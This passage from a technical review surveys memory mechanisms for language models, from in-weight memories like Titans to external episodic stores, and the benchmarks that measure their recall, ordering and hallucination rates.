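Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, store the past in the weights of a small neural network, which keep changing while the model reads. For each token, the network $M$ should return the token's value $v_t$ when given its key $k_t$. The error is $\lVert M(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2$, and its gradient shows how to change the weights to reduce it. A large gradient means that the memory did not expect the token. The update is:

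$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell_t \qquad M_t = (1 - \alpha_t) M_{t-1} + S_t$$

The term $\nabla \ell_t$ is the gradient, and $\theta_t$ sets the step size. The factor $\eta_t$ carries over some earlier surprise, so the memory also records what follows a surprising moment. The factor $\alpha_t$ controls forgetting, and setting it to 1 erases the old memory.

Suppose the memory is a single number that starts at 0, with $\theta = 0.25$ and no carry-over or forgetting. Reading a value of 4 twice under the same key moves it to 2, then to 3. Reading a value of 0 under that key then moves it to 1.5, which matches neither value. A key-value cache would hold all three entries separately. A real network has many weights and can keep different keys apart, but similar keys can still interfere with each other.

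Titans nevertheless did well on three needle-in-a-haystack tests. Behrouz and colleagues trained models of up to 760 million parameters on 4,000-token inputs and tested them on 16,000-token inputs. The memory alone scored 96.2%, 80.2% and 80.6%. Combined with attention over short segments of the text, it scored 98.4%, 97.4% and 95.2%. Mamba2, another model with a compressed memory, scored at most 5.4%.

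In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt Titans because its code was not public. The memory raised a ranking score for film recommendations from 0.34 to 0.44, but a standard model still did slightly better. When they froze the rest of the model and updated only the memory, performance did not improve and eventually declined. Their inputs had at most 512 items, so these results provide little evidence about very long texts. *ATLAS* (2025), a successor to Titans, measures surprise over a stretch of text instead of one token at a time. Once cleared, its memory typically carries nothing over to a new text.

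| System | What it stores | Does the store grow? | What it can recall exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM-LLM, EpMAN | Keys and values of every token | Yes | Any stored text, if the search finds it |
| Larimar | A matrix of encoded texts | No | Most short facts, up to about one per row |
| Titans | Weights of a small network | No | Often a distinctive needle, with no guarantee |

### Effects on hallucination in long text

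None of the experiments above checked the claims in a long piece of generated text. EM-LLM wrote summaries, but LongBench scores them by word overlap with a reference summary, so a summary with one invented figure can still score well. The EpMAN tests required only short answers, and the language tests of Titans involved predicting text, choosing among answers and finding facts.

Kollias, Das and Chaudhury (2024), in *Generation Constraint Scaling Can Mitigate Hallucination*, came closer with 238 biographies. For each person they had a GPT-3 biography, often full of errors, and the real Wikipedia article. They wrote pairs into Larimar's memory, each made up of a GPT-3 sentence and the true sentence that should follow it. They then gave Larimar only the GPT-3 sentence and had it write the next one.

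At first the results overlapped less with Wikipedia than those of GRACE, a method that edits a model's facts, scoring 0.39 against 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kollias and colleagues noticed that the vectors read from memory pointed in almost the same direction as those written to it, but were three to four times too short. Multiplying them by four raised the score to 0.72.

This repair works well for Larimar and takes little computation, but it is weak evidence about hallucination. The true sentences were already in memory, so the test measured how well the system could reproduce them. Overlap with those sentences doesn't measure accuracy. In the published example, the article says that the physician John Russell Reynolds trained at University College, London. The improved version says he was educated "in Parliament", which appears in neither source.

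It is unknown whether any of these memories would reduce false claims in a report of several thousand words, and they could even add some. In EM-LLM, the model's own earlier sentences would presumably be stored with the source, and the search treats all tokens alike. The search could therefore retrieve an earlier mistake as if it were evidence, which might worsen self-conditioning. To find out, researchers would have to give such a system a long source, let it write at length and check every claim.

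### How models remember order

Episodic memory includes when something happened as well as what happened. *Assessing Episodic Memory in LLMs with Sequence Order Recall Tasks* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2024) adapted a test from psychology in which a person or model sees two extracts from a book and says which came first. Models were up to 95% accurate when the extracts came from a 250-word text in their context, but did worse with longer texts. With retrieval, accuracy stayed below 65%. The retriever returned two passages in order of similarity to the question, so the model could not tell from that order which came first in the book. Training models on the books did not help significantly either.

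In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism behind models' memory for order. Two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, read the whole of Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* and then judged the order of pairs of 50-word extracts. Ninety-seven people who had finished the novel within the past 30 days did the same from memory. Both people and models were near chance when the extracts were close together and more accurate when they were far apart. The models were at least 70% accurate on the most distant pairs.

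Pink and colleagues shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences to test whether the models were working out the order from the plot, since the murder has to come before its solution. Accuracy barely changed, so the models must have relied mainly on where the text had appeared.

Pink and colleagues then examined the value cache. In some attention heads, the values contained a signal that changed steadily from the start of the text to the end, like a page number. They located the signal using 60,000 random nouns, then confirmed that it also tracked position in a parliamentary transcript and the shuffled novels.

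When each model reread an extract in the question, one attention head in particular attended to the extract's original place in the novel and retrieved the position signal from there. Pink and colleagues call this temporal context reinstatement.

They also tested whether the models depended on it. Removing the signal from that head while the model read the extracts in the question lowered accuracy by 10% to 15%, leaving it near chance on average. In the smaller model, no other head had this effect. Strengthening the signal by a factor of 1.75 raised the smaller model's accuracy by up to 9%, so the model had the information but underused it. These interventions are better evidence of causation than a correlation between attention and errors would be. Smaller experiments found a similar head in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, but larger current models remain untested.

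### The comparison with human memory

In the order test, people and models both find it easier to order events that are far apart, but almost any imprecise sense of position would produce that pattern. The experiment identified the mechanism only in the models, because nobody can remove a comparable signal from a reader's brain. Pink and colleagues also say that agreement between people and models on individual pairs needs improvement.

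The evidence for human-like event boundaries is weaker. Fountas and colleagues compared EM-LLM's boundaries with those people reported in three short podcasts. Boundaries based on surprise were closer to the human ones than boundaries at fixed intervals. But this result depended on how they measured closeness, because standard correlations and simple distances showed very little difference between the methods.

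The people and models also took the test under very different conditions. The readers had finished the novel days or weeks earlier and had forgotten much of it. The models answered immediately, with every token still in the cache, so their mistakes came from failing to use a complete record.

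## Episodic memory as an external record of events

A system can also keep its episodic memory outside the model, in an ordinary database. This works with any language model, including commercial ones whose weights and key-value cache outsiders can't access. The recorded events may come from a novel, months of conversation or an agent's own notes.

### Extracting, writing, updating and recalling

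Suppose Ana tells an assistant on 3 March, "I'm working from Lisbon now", and on 9 March, "I moved to Porto today." In the first operation, extraction, a language model picks out the events worth keeping. The model must replace "I" with "Ana" and "today" with "9 March", because each entry has to make sense without the surrounding conversation. The second operation writes the entry to the store, usually with separate fields for participants, place and time, and an embedding of the description.

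The third operation updates or links existing entries. When Ana's address changes from Lisbon to Porto, the software can keep both addresses, instead of overwriting the first, by closing the Lisbon entry so that it covers 3 to 9 March and opening a Porto entry that starts on 9 March. *Narrative World Model* (2026), which describes a memory for writing fiction, gives facts this kind of validity period.

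The fourth operation is recall. Someone asks where Ana was on 5 March, a date that neither entry mentions. Both entries contain Ana's name, a Portuguese city and a date in March, so their embeddings may be almost equally similar to the question's. If the Porto entry scores 0.81 and the Lisbon entry 0.80, a search by similarity alone puts Porto first. Simple rules about dates can fail too:

| Rule for choosing an entry | Answer for 5 March | Answer for 8 March |
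|---|---|---|
| Most similar text | Either city | Either city |
| Most recent entry | Porto | Porto |
| Nearest date | Lisbon | Porto |
| Latest entry on or before the date | Lisbon | Lisbon |

Only the last rule gives the right answer for both dates. Even that answer is an inference, since Ana could have spent 5 March on a day trip. If she mentions on 12 March that she was in Braga on 5 March, the store needs to record the dates of both the event and the message. With only the message date, it would place her in Braga a week late.

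### Generative Semantic Workspaces

*Beyond Fact Retrieval* (Rajesh, Holur et al., 2025; presented at AAAI 2026) introduces the Generative Semantic Workspace (GSW), a memory that tracks people and things as their situation changes. An Operator turns each short passage into a structured record, and a Reconciler merges it with the earlier records. Both are prompts to GPT-4o, so neither needs training.

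#### The Operator and the Reconciler

The software first replaces pronouns with names throughout a chapter, then splits it into three-sentence pieces. For each piece, the Operator lists the "actors", meaning people, organisations, places, dates and objects. It gives each actor a role, which indicates what the actor is likely to do, and a state, which narrows that down. In one example, police officers arrest a man, Jonathan Miller, after a robbery. His role is "criminal" and his state is "captured", so he is less likely to flee than a criminal who is still free.

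The Operator also records the actions that connect the actors, and writes questions that later text may answer, such as when Miller's trial will be. A separate step groups the actors that share a place or a time. For example, the officers and Miller must be in the same part of town during the arrest, even if the text gives the location for only one of them.

The Reconciler then matches actors across pieces, adds new roles and states with a time stamp, and keeps the old ones. If a later sentence reveals the date of an event, the date passes to every actor linked to that event. The Reconciler also checks whether the new text answers any open questions. Rajesh and colleagues write the whole update as:

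$$P(M_n \mid C_{0:n}) = \sum_{M_{n-1},\, W_n} P(M_n \mid M_{n-1}, W_n)\, P(M_{n-1} \mid C_{0:n-1})\, P(W_n \mid C_n)$$

$C_n$ is the newest piece of text, $W_n$ the Operator's record of it, and $M_n$ the workspace after the update. The formula sums over every possible earlier workspace and every possible reading of the new text. The working system doesn't calculate these probabilities, because GPT-4o writes only one version of each record. As in the formula, though, earlier text affects the new workspace only through the old one, so if the Operator leaves out a detail, the Reconciler can't recover it later.

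#### How it answers a question

One test question asks for all the places where Carter Stewart took part in a scientific conference. The system extracts the names from the question and looks for actors with matching names. For each match, it fetches a short summary that GPT-4o has written from the actor's roles, states, places and times. It ranks the summaries by similarity to the question and gives the highest-ranked ones to GPT-4o, which writes the answer.

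One of the two conferences was at the Metropolitan Museum of Art on 22 September 2026. The museum, the date and Stewart's name appear in three different paragraphs of the chapter, which is narrated by another attendee of the talk. GSW's summary of Stewart combines all three facts, and GSW named both conference sites correctly. GraphRAG, which retrieves summaries of groups of related entities, missed one site and invented two.

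### What EpBench measured

The question about Stewart comes from the Episodic Memory Benchmark, or EpBench, which Huet, Houidi and Rossi introduced in 2025. For each chapter of its synthetic books, a program picks a date, place, person and event, and a language model writes the chapter from them. The same people, places and dates recur in different combinations, so a system has to tell similar events apart. The main version has 200 chapters, about 103,000 tokens and 686 questions. Some questions match no event, and others need information from as many as 17 chapters.

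Rajesh and colleagues compared GSW with four retrieval systems. All of them used GPT-4o to write the answers and drew on no more than 17 chapters per question:

| Method | Recall, six or more matching events | F1, no matching event | F1, all questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSW | 0.822 | 0.978 | 0.850 | 3,587 |
| HippoRAG2 | 0.675 | 0.829 | 0.753 | 8,771 |
| Embedding search | 0.624 | 0.906 | 0.771 | 8,771 |
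| GraphRAG | 0.537 | 0.950 | 0.714 | 7,340 |
| LightRAG | 0.458 | 0.946 | 0.678 | 40,476 |

The reported gain of "up to 20%" is the relative difference in recall between GSW and HippoRAG2 on the questions with the most matching events. If such a question has ten correct answers, GSW finds about eight and HippoRAG2 about seven. On questions with one matching event, GSW had the same recall as embedding search and a slightly higher F1 (0.744 against 0.726). The structured record therefore helps mainly when the answer is spread over several chapters.

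GSW used 51% fewer tokens per question than GraphRAG, the system with the next-lowest use, because it passes on short summaries instead of chapters. That figure excludes building the memory, which cost about $15 for the 200 chapters. Each question then cost about 0.9 cents, compared with 2.2 cents for embedding search, so it takes about 1,160 questions for the saving to cover the $15.

On a version ten times as long, GSW's F1 was 0.773, compared with 0.675 for embedding search. On a short, 20-chapter version, it did no better than GPT-4o given the whole book.

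#### Reasons for caution

Part of GSW's lead over HippoRAG2 may come from a stronger model. GSW used GPT-4o to build its memory, while HippoRAG2 used the smaller GPT-4o-mini to build its index.

Synthetic books also suit GSW's method of finding actors by name. In a test on 548 of the questions, exact name matching without the final ranking step gave an F1 of 0.846. Two versions that used embedding similarity instead scored 0.817 and 0.756. Exact matching works well when every chapter uses a character's full name, but it would work less well on a novel that calls the same woman Ana, Dr Silva and "the surgeon".

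The experiment also tested less updating than the design suggests, because the Reconciler merged pieces only within a chapter. The finished memory was therefore 200 separate workspaces. This is enough for EpBench, where each chapter describes its own event. But if Ana arrived in Lisbon in one chapter and left in another, GSW would fetch two summaries, and the model writing the answer would have to work out when her stay ended.

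Some evidence suggests that the Operator works on real text. Human annotators preferred its records of news reports to those of three older language-analysis systems in 70% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the topic and the system. But GSW was not tested on answering questions about the news reports.

### Following associations between entries

GSW looks up the names in the question, but the evidence may be in an entry that mentions none of them. HippoRAG, which Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues introduced in 2024, breaks text into short statements and links similar phrases across documents, so a search can follow the links from one document to another. The later version, HippoRAG2, had the highest precision on EpBench questions with six or more matching events, at 0.940 compared with GSW's 0.890.

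Rajesh and colleagues attribute HippoRAG2's strengths and weaknesses to its passing on whole chapters. This means it doesn't need to extract every date and place correctly in advance, but the irrelevant text in those chapters can mislead the model that writes the answer. On the question about Carter Stewart, the model had both of the right chapters and still added three wrong locations. HippoRAG2 also did worst of the five systems on questions with no matching event.

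*RippleMem* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies association to long conversations. Suppose a user asks an assistant to choose a restaurant for dinner with a friend. The first search finds the dinner plan but misses the friend's food allergy, which came up weeks earlier in a conversation with no mention of dinner. RippleMem links entries that are similar in meaning or share participants, places or times. After the first search, a language model identifies what is still missing and which retrieved entries might lead to it. The software then searches only the entries linked to the ones the model selected.

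On LoCoMo, a set of questions about very long conversations, RippleMem answered 87.1% correctly, compared with 83.1% without the search through linked entries. Ji and colleagues conclude that a first search often misses supporting evidence. GPT-4.1-mini both wrote and judged the answers, so the absolute scores may be too high, but the same judge scored both versions.

Links based on time don't guarantee the right date. RippleMem gives two entries a time score of 1 if their periods overlap, and otherwise:

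$$e^{-\Delta/\tau}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the two periods and $\tau$ sets how quickly the score falls. Suppose $\tau$ is two days and the system is looking for evidence about 8 March. The Porto entry is one day away and scores 0.61. An entry that places Ana in Lisbon on 3 March alone is five days away and scores 0.08. The Lisbon entry would score 1 if it covered her whole stay.

RippleMem's results on questions about time were mixed. It did better than the other systems on LoCoMo's time questions. On the time questions in LongMemEval-S, another test of long conversations, it scored 76.7% in one comparison, below two competitors at 83.5% and 85.7%. In a second comparison, with a larger embedding model and a different judge, it came first with 84.2%.

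### Keeping a timeline

Answering some questions requires recalling several events in order. *ARTEM*, presented by Tan, Subagdja and Tan at the same AAAI conference, describes a memory that stores each event's time, place, participants and content in four separate channels. The time is a number from 0 to 1 that marks the event's position between the earliest and latest dates in the book. The other three channels are embeddings. The software retrieves an event only if it matches the question closely enough in every channel that the question mentions. It can return all matches, only the latest one, or all of them sorted by time.

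On EpBench's chronological questions, ARTEM scored an F1 of 0.585, compared with 0.290 for Gemini 2 Pro, the best of 13 language models that read the book directly. Tan and colleagues credit the explicit record of time, since software that has a date for every event can sort the events. The result fits the earlier finding that models keep a signal of position in their cache but underuse it. But these language models are from early 2025 or before, so the size of the gap may be out of date.

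Finding the events was harder than sorting them. On questions with six or more matching events, ARTEM's F1 was 0.51, below the 0.59 of GPT-4o with ordinary retrieval. ARTEM wrote its answers with a much smaller, 14-billion-parameter model. The test left out 52 of 600 questions, mostly ones with many events.

Strict matching helps ARTEM avoid inventing events. It scored 0.95 on questions that matched no event. But its threshold for time accepts only an exact match, so for the question about Ana on 5 March, it would presumably find nothing and give no answer. That is safer than answering "Porto", but it misses an answer that the record supports.

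#### One entry for each appearance

A timeline can also record how a person changes. *Respecting Temporal-Causal Consistency* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that many graph-based memories merge every mention of a character into a single entry. In the first Harry Potter book, Hermione follows rules strictly at first but later breaks several to help her friends. A merged entry may describe only the early Hermione, even when the question is about the later one.

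E²RAG keeps a separate entry for each part of the text in which a character appears, and links each entry to the events in that part. E²RAG was tested on ChronoQA, a set of 497 questions about nine works of fiction. Three language models graded the answers from 1 to 10. The best version of E²RAG averaged 7.13, compared with 6.88 for LightRAG, the best competitor.

That version searched with GPT-4o-mini's guess at the answer as well as the question. Without the guess, E²RAG scored 6.71, below LightRAG and two versions of GraphRAG, so separate entries alone did not produce the gain. Zhang and colleagues explain that a guess contains more names and events to match than a short question does. That is plausible, but the guesses may also have been unusually good because the books include *Harry Potter* and the Sherlock Holmes stories, which were almost certainly in the model's training data.

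### Recovering a whole episode

In conversation, the meaning of one message often depends on the messages around it. *Reconstructing the Right Episode* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company rule that new projects must run on a single consumer graphics card or an ordinary processor. When a user asks much later which model to choose for a project, a search may return a message that recommends a model but miss the message that makes the rule apply.

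SCALE-QA, a test published in August 2026, has 3,000 multiple-choice questions. Each depends on something said earlier in a long conversation that mixes unrelated topics without marking where each one ends. The questions use invented rules, so a model that answers from general knowledge will usually choose a wrong option.

The TSIM system divides a conversation into episodes as the conversation proceeds. It compares each message with the average embedding of the recent messages in the current episode and starts a new episode if the similarity falls below 0.70, subject to a minimum and maximum episode length. TSIM then indexes each episode by its individual messages, by a shortened version of its text, and by the group of similar episodes it belongs to. A match in any of these raises the score of the whole episode, and the model reads the highest-scoring episodes.

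These are the results for GPT-4o-mini when Feng and colleagues added the parts of TSIM one at a time, on conversations of 128,000 tokens:

| Version | Evidence found | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard retrieval, five passages | 5.6% | 26.2% |
| Blocks of fixed length | 35.0% | 43.4% |
| Episodes divided by topic | 52.2% | 55.5% |
| Full TSIM | 74.3% | 74.2% |

Random guessing would score 25%, so standard retrieval did little better than chance here. Dividing the text by topic instead of into fixed blocks added 12 points, and the three-way index added another 19. Feng and colleagues explain the gains by noting that a retrieved passage can omit the neighbouring message that makes a rule binding. HippoRAG answered 31.0% correctly in the main comparison with this model, which suggests that links between phrases don't replace the surrounding conversation.

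TSIM's advantage depended on the competing system and the model. In that comparison, it scored 17.6 points higher than a carefully tuned passage search. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 5.6 points higher than MemGPT, which moves information in and out of the context window.

SCALE-QA may also make episodes easier to find than they are in practice. Its conversations combine separate dialogues with unrelated chat, so the topic tends to change abruptly. In a real conversation, one subject can drift into the next, and a rule may take shape over several days. TSIM still led on LongMemEval-S, where it answered 71.0% correctly, compared with 61.2% for fixed-size passages.

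### Consulting the record while writing a story

A writer of long fiction needs the same record for a different purpose, to keep each new chapter consistent with the earlier ones. *Generating Long-form Story Using Dynamic Hierarchical Outlining with Memory-Enhancement* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents DOME, a system that does this. DOME first plans a story in five broad stages. When it reaches a stage, it expands it into three detailed sections and writes them one by one.

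After each section, DOME uses a language model to turn every sentence into a short record with a subject, an action, an object and a chapter number. "Ana moved to Porto" in chapter 3 becomes (Ana, moved to, Porto, 3). Before writing the next section, it searches these records for the people and things in the plan. A language model scores each result for relevance, and the highest-scoring ones go into the prompt.

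#### How Wang and colleagues counted contradictions

The same records were also used to check the finished story. Software grouped records that might conflict, such as those about the same person, and a language model judged whether they did. The conflict rate is the number of conflicting records divided by the total number of records.

Wang and colleagues used Qwen1.5-72B, an open-weight model, to write 20 stories of about 7,000 words each. The share of conflicting records was 4.52% without the memory and 0.56% with it. Each story produced about 400 records, so roughly two per story still conflicted with the memory in use. Human readers also ranked the stories written with memory as more consistent.

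The comparison overstates the benefit of the memory, because the version without it could see only the last two exchanges with the model and so wrote the end of the story with almost no access to the beginning. The conflict rate also depends on the extracted records. If the language model leaves Ana's move out of the records, the memory can't supply it and the check can't find a contradiction about it.

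#### A retest with newer models

Two years later, Wan and Chen used DOME with current models to write stories of about 10,000 words, and a separate judge looked for contradictions in the full text. With both models, DOME's stories had more contradictions than stories the model wrote in one response without external memory. The rates per 10,000 words were 16.8 with DOME and 9.3 without it for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 11.4 and 8.0 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

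One likely reason is that a current model writing in one response can see its entire story so far, while DOME gives it an outline and a few extracted records. Wan and Chen also criticise DOME for choosing records by matching names, whether or not the writer needs those records. Although their retest used software designed for an older model and they were promoting a competing system, the differences are large.

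Writing everything in one response also has limits. Only 21% of DeepSeek's first attempts came within 20% of the requested 10,000 words, and a full novel is far longer.

Wan and Chen's own system, whose structured record and search tools reduced contradictions in longer stories, puts the outline and the record in each chapter's prompt but no earlier prose. After writing a chapter, the model updates three lists:

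- **Characters:** each has a current description with location, goals, relationships, knowledge and possessions. A new description replaces the old one.
- **Past events:** the model adds events that matter later and that the outline doesn't mention.
- **Promises to the reader:** these include planted clues and unanswered questions. The model removes each one when the story resolves it.

With both models, 10,000-word stories written this way had fewer contradictions than DOME's or those written in one response. Replacing old descriptions keeps the record short. Even when a story reached 100,000 words, the record held only about a dozen characters and fewer than ten open promises. But once Ana's location changes to Porto, her character entry no longer mentions Lisbon. To write a flashback to 5 March, the model would need to find her earlier address among the past events or search the old chapters.

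#### Facts, beliefs and the order of telling

A single list of facts is not enough for fiction. DOME's chapter numbers give the order in which the story tells events, which can differ from the order in which they happened, as in a flashback. *Narrative World Model* records both orders and answers questions about a chapter using only the chapters up to that point. *ConWriter* (2026) stores the premise, character profiles and rules of the world separately from events and relationships that change.

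A memory can also separate what is true in the story from what a character believes. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) stores the two separately and reports the highest overall writing quality on three tests, though writing quality is a broader measure than consistency. If Ana moves to Porto without telling her brother, he may still look for her in Lisbon. A model whose memory doesn't store his belief separately could treat that scene as a contradiction, or have him travel to Porto for no reason.

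## Errors in what memory systems store and recall

A memory entry is usually a short text written by a language model, so it can contain a hallucination like any other output. Suppose Ana says, "I moved to Porto. I start a new job in May," and the model stores "Ana moved to Porto because of her new job." Ana never gave a reason for the move. She could notice and correct this mistake in an ordinary reply, but she may never see it in a memory store. If someone later asks whether Ana would leave Porto if she lost her job, the system recalls the entry as evidence. A model that follows it faithfully will answer wrongly, and the system may then store that answer as a new entry.

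Better search doesn't correct a false entry in memory. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) points out that even a perfect retriever would return it. Rules that store whatever is relevant, new or recent don't keep false entries out either. If Alice graduated in 2012, "Alice graduated in 2015" meets all of those criteria as easily as the true date.

*Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) examined 400 entries that two memory-writing programs had produced from long conversations. Depending on the set of conversations, 17% to 21% of the entries still lacked support after a search of the earlier messages.

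### How HaluMem tests each stage

Most tests of memory ask questions at the end of a long history, so a wrong answer doesn't show which stage failed. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), first released in November 2025, scores storing, updating and answering separately.

They invented 20 users, each with a job, a state of health, relationships and tastes, then planned 10 to 20 years of changes, such as promotions, illnesses and new preferences. A language model turned these changes into events, listed the facts that a memory system should store from each event, and wrote conversations between the user and an assistant. In some conversations, the assistant says something false about the user, who doesn't respond to it. A good memory system should ignore these distractors.

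The Medium version has 3,467 questions and 14,948 listed facts, of which 2,648 are distractors. Each user's conversations run to about 160,000 tokens. The Long version keeps the same facts and questions but adds unrelated exchanges, such as mathematics problems, to reach a million tokens per user. Eight annotators checked 700 conversations and rated 95.7% of the facts and questions correct.

After each conversation, GPT-4o compares the system's new entries with the list. If the conversation changed an old fact, the test retrieves the ten most relevant entries and checks whether they include the change. To test answers, the system supplies 20 entries per question and GPT-4o writes the answer, then marks it. These are the results for the Medium version:

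| System | Facts stored | Entries correct | Distractors ignored | Updates correct | Answers correct | Answers hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 44.9% | 62.1% | 67.2% | 15.2% |
| Zep | not measured | not measured | not measured | 47.3% | 55.5% | 21.9% |
| Mem0 with a graph | 43.3% | 61.9% | 55.7% | 24.5% | 54.7% | 19.3% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 51.8% | 16.4% | 54.1% | 22.2% |
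| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 25.5% | 53.0% | 19.2% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 80.8% | 5.2% | 35.3% | 30.0% |

Zep cannot list the entries from one conversation, so Chen and colleagues could not score its extraction. The remaining answers were omissions, in which the system lacked the information.

MemOS stored the most facts, partly by writing 71,793 entries for about 12,300 real facts, but it also stored more than half of the distractors. Most of its errors were in entries that matched no listed fact. The published counts imply that only about 14% of those entries were correct, compared with 86% of the entries that did match one.

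### How early losses limit the answer

A memory system can't update a fact it never stored. Mem0 made 25.5% of the required updates correctly and missed 74.0%. It got fewer than 1% wrong, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because it attempted so few.

The Long version shows how such losses affect the final answers. When unrelated chat surrounded the same facts, Mem0 wrote 2,433 entries instead of 16,291, and the share of facts it stored fell from 42.9% to 3.2%. The share of questions it answered correctly fell from 53.0% to 28.1%. The 28.1% overstates how much it remembered, because 24% of the questions ask about details that never came up, and a system with an empty store could get those right by declining to answer.

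Questions that need several facts are affected more. If a system's chances of storing two facts are independent, the rates in the table mean that MemOS stores both 55% of the time and Mem0 18%.

*MemTrace* (2026) gives more direct evidence that most of the errors arise before the model answers. On 80 hard questions, memory systems averaged 16.9% correct, but the answering model got 82.5% right when it received the relevant evidence directly. The memory systems' average is low partly because of selection, since half of the questions were ones that all 13 systems had failed.

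Several of HaluMem's creators also worked on MemOS, the top scorer, so the ranking calls for some caution. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) introduced a newer system, MOSAIC, in *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents*. It stored 83.9% of the facts in HaluMem's Medium version and answered 73.1% of the questions correctly. The researchers copied the other systems' scores from the HaluMem paper and ran MOSAIC on a model from February 2026, so the newer model may explain part of the gain. MOSAIC made 55.8% of the updates correctly, which was still fewer than MemOS.

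### Four kinds of memory error

Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya, in *Conversational Hallucination Drift* (2026), divide memory failures into omission, confabulation, distortion and commission. Suppose Ana's only relevant message says that she moved to Porto in March, and someone asks about her home. These invented answers illustrate the four types, with distortion and commission used in their ordinary sense:

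| Type | Answer | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "I have no record of where Ana lives." | The search missed the entry, and the model admitted it |
| Confabulation | "Ana lives in Faro." | The model had the Porto entry in its context but made up an answer |
| Distortion | "Ana moved to Porto in May." | The event is real, but a detail has changed |
| Commission | "Ana bought a flat in Porto." | The answer adds an event that never happened |

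Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya tested one main model, Qwen3-32B, on LongMemEval's 500 questions about long chat histories. It answered 24.9% correctly. Three annotators labelled the results and agreed closely, with an agreement score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

The distinction between omission and confabulation matters most for choosing a remedy because, as with retrieved documents, a better search can correct an omission but not a confabulation. HaluMem's hallucination rate doesn't separate these cases, since a wrong answer counts the same whether or not the evidence was among the 20 entries. A stronger model might confabulate less than Qwen3-32B, though *MemTrace* also found that about one answer in six was wrong when the model had the evidence.

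### Outdated and conflicting entries

When Ana moves, a system can overwrite her old address, keep both addresses with dates, or store both and let the model choose between them when it answers. It also has to assess whether the new information is reliable, so that it changes the record after a correction from Ana but not after a rumour about her.

Ding and Wu (2026), in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*, tested both abilities with 56 short histories. Half of their 224 questions came from histories with a valid update, and half from histories in which the system should have kept the old fact. The same model, Gemini 3 Flash, answered from each system's memory:

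| System | Correct after a valid update | Correct when the old fact should stay | Previous value recalled | Source and status of the information recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 91.1% | 85.7% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Cognee | 75.0% | 88.4% | 96% | 64.5% |
| LangMem | 63.4% | 67.0% | 68% | 46.8% |
| Graphiti, used by Zep | 58.9% | 66.1% | 96% | 41.9% |
| MemoryOS | 54.5% | 66.1% | 89% | 33.9% |
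| Mem0 | 28.6% | 54.5% | 71% | 17.7% |

LangMem and Graphiti had similar overall scores, at 65.2% and 62.5%. LangMem, which merges entries aggressively, gave the current value more often than Graphiti (80.4% against 66.1%) but lost more of the history. It would therefore be better than Graphiti at recalling where Ana lives now, but worse at recalling where she lived before.

Keeping both values works only if the search finds the right one. In an example from a different paper also called *MemTrace* (2026), a user's count of bird species rose from 27 to 32. The store held both numbers, but the search returned only the old one. To address this, *ConvMemory v3* (Pan, 2026) adds a layer after the search that looks for later messages that correct or replace a recalled entry.

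The newest entry isn't always the right one either. *MemConflict* (2026) treats an entry as useful only if it is factually correct, valid at the relevant time and applicable to the situation. Ana may refuse meetings before ten at her own office but accept them when she visits a client. Both entries are true, so replacing one with the other would lose information.

### Deciding what to forget

Stores grow with use, which makes searches slower and adds more entries that compete with the right one. Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi (2026), in *Selective Forgetting*, store conversations as a graph of people, events and other items, and give each item a score:

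$$\text{score} = 0.35R + 0.25F + 0.20C + 0.20A$$

$R$ stands for recency and halves every 90 days after the system last used the item. $F$ rises logarithmically with the number of uses, and $C$ rises logarithmically with the number of links to other items. $A$ halves every 1,000 conversational turns after the item entered the graph. The system is designed to run the check every 400 turns and delete every item that scores below 0.10, along with its links.

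Suppose Ana mentions her favourite café every week but mentioned her penicillin allergy only once, 270 days and 3,000 turns ago. With plausible values for use and links, the scores would be:

| Item | R | F | C | A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite café | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.54 |
| Penicillin allergy | 0.125 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.09 |

The system would keep the fact about the café and delete the one about the allergy. The formula doesn't measure how much harm a missing fact could do, so it can't distinguish a fact that is rarely needed but very important from one that is never needed.

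To test the rule, Rusu and colleagues merged the chat histories for all 500 LongMemEval questions into one graph and applied the rule once. It removed 9.8% of the 27,021 items and 9.5% of the stored data. Word overlap with the reference answers barely changed, but the number of answers judged correct fell from 150 to 142, a drop of 1.6 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 0.6, so the rule could have no effect on accuracy or could reduce it by more than twice the measured drop.

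The experiment did not compare the rule with random deletion. If each correct answer depended on exactly one item, deleting 9.8% of items at random would lose about 15 correct answers, or 3 points. The rule lost eight, which looks better, but the interval includes both figures. The experiment shows that a system can delete about a tenth of this graph while losing few correct answers, but not that the scoring formula chooses items better than random deletion would. Moving low-scoring items to an archive would shrink the main store without making mistakes permanent.

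### Keeping the original text

A system can avoid some extraction errors by storing the conversation itself. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) compared retrieval from verbatim passages with retrieval from entries that a model had extracted:

| Test | Verbatim passages | Extracted entries |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 43.9% | 28.0% |
| LongMemEval-S | 67.4% | 45.4% |

Some of the gap comes from passage length. When the verbatim pieces were about as short as the extracted entries and the total amount of text was equal, the verbatim pieces led by only 5.7 points.

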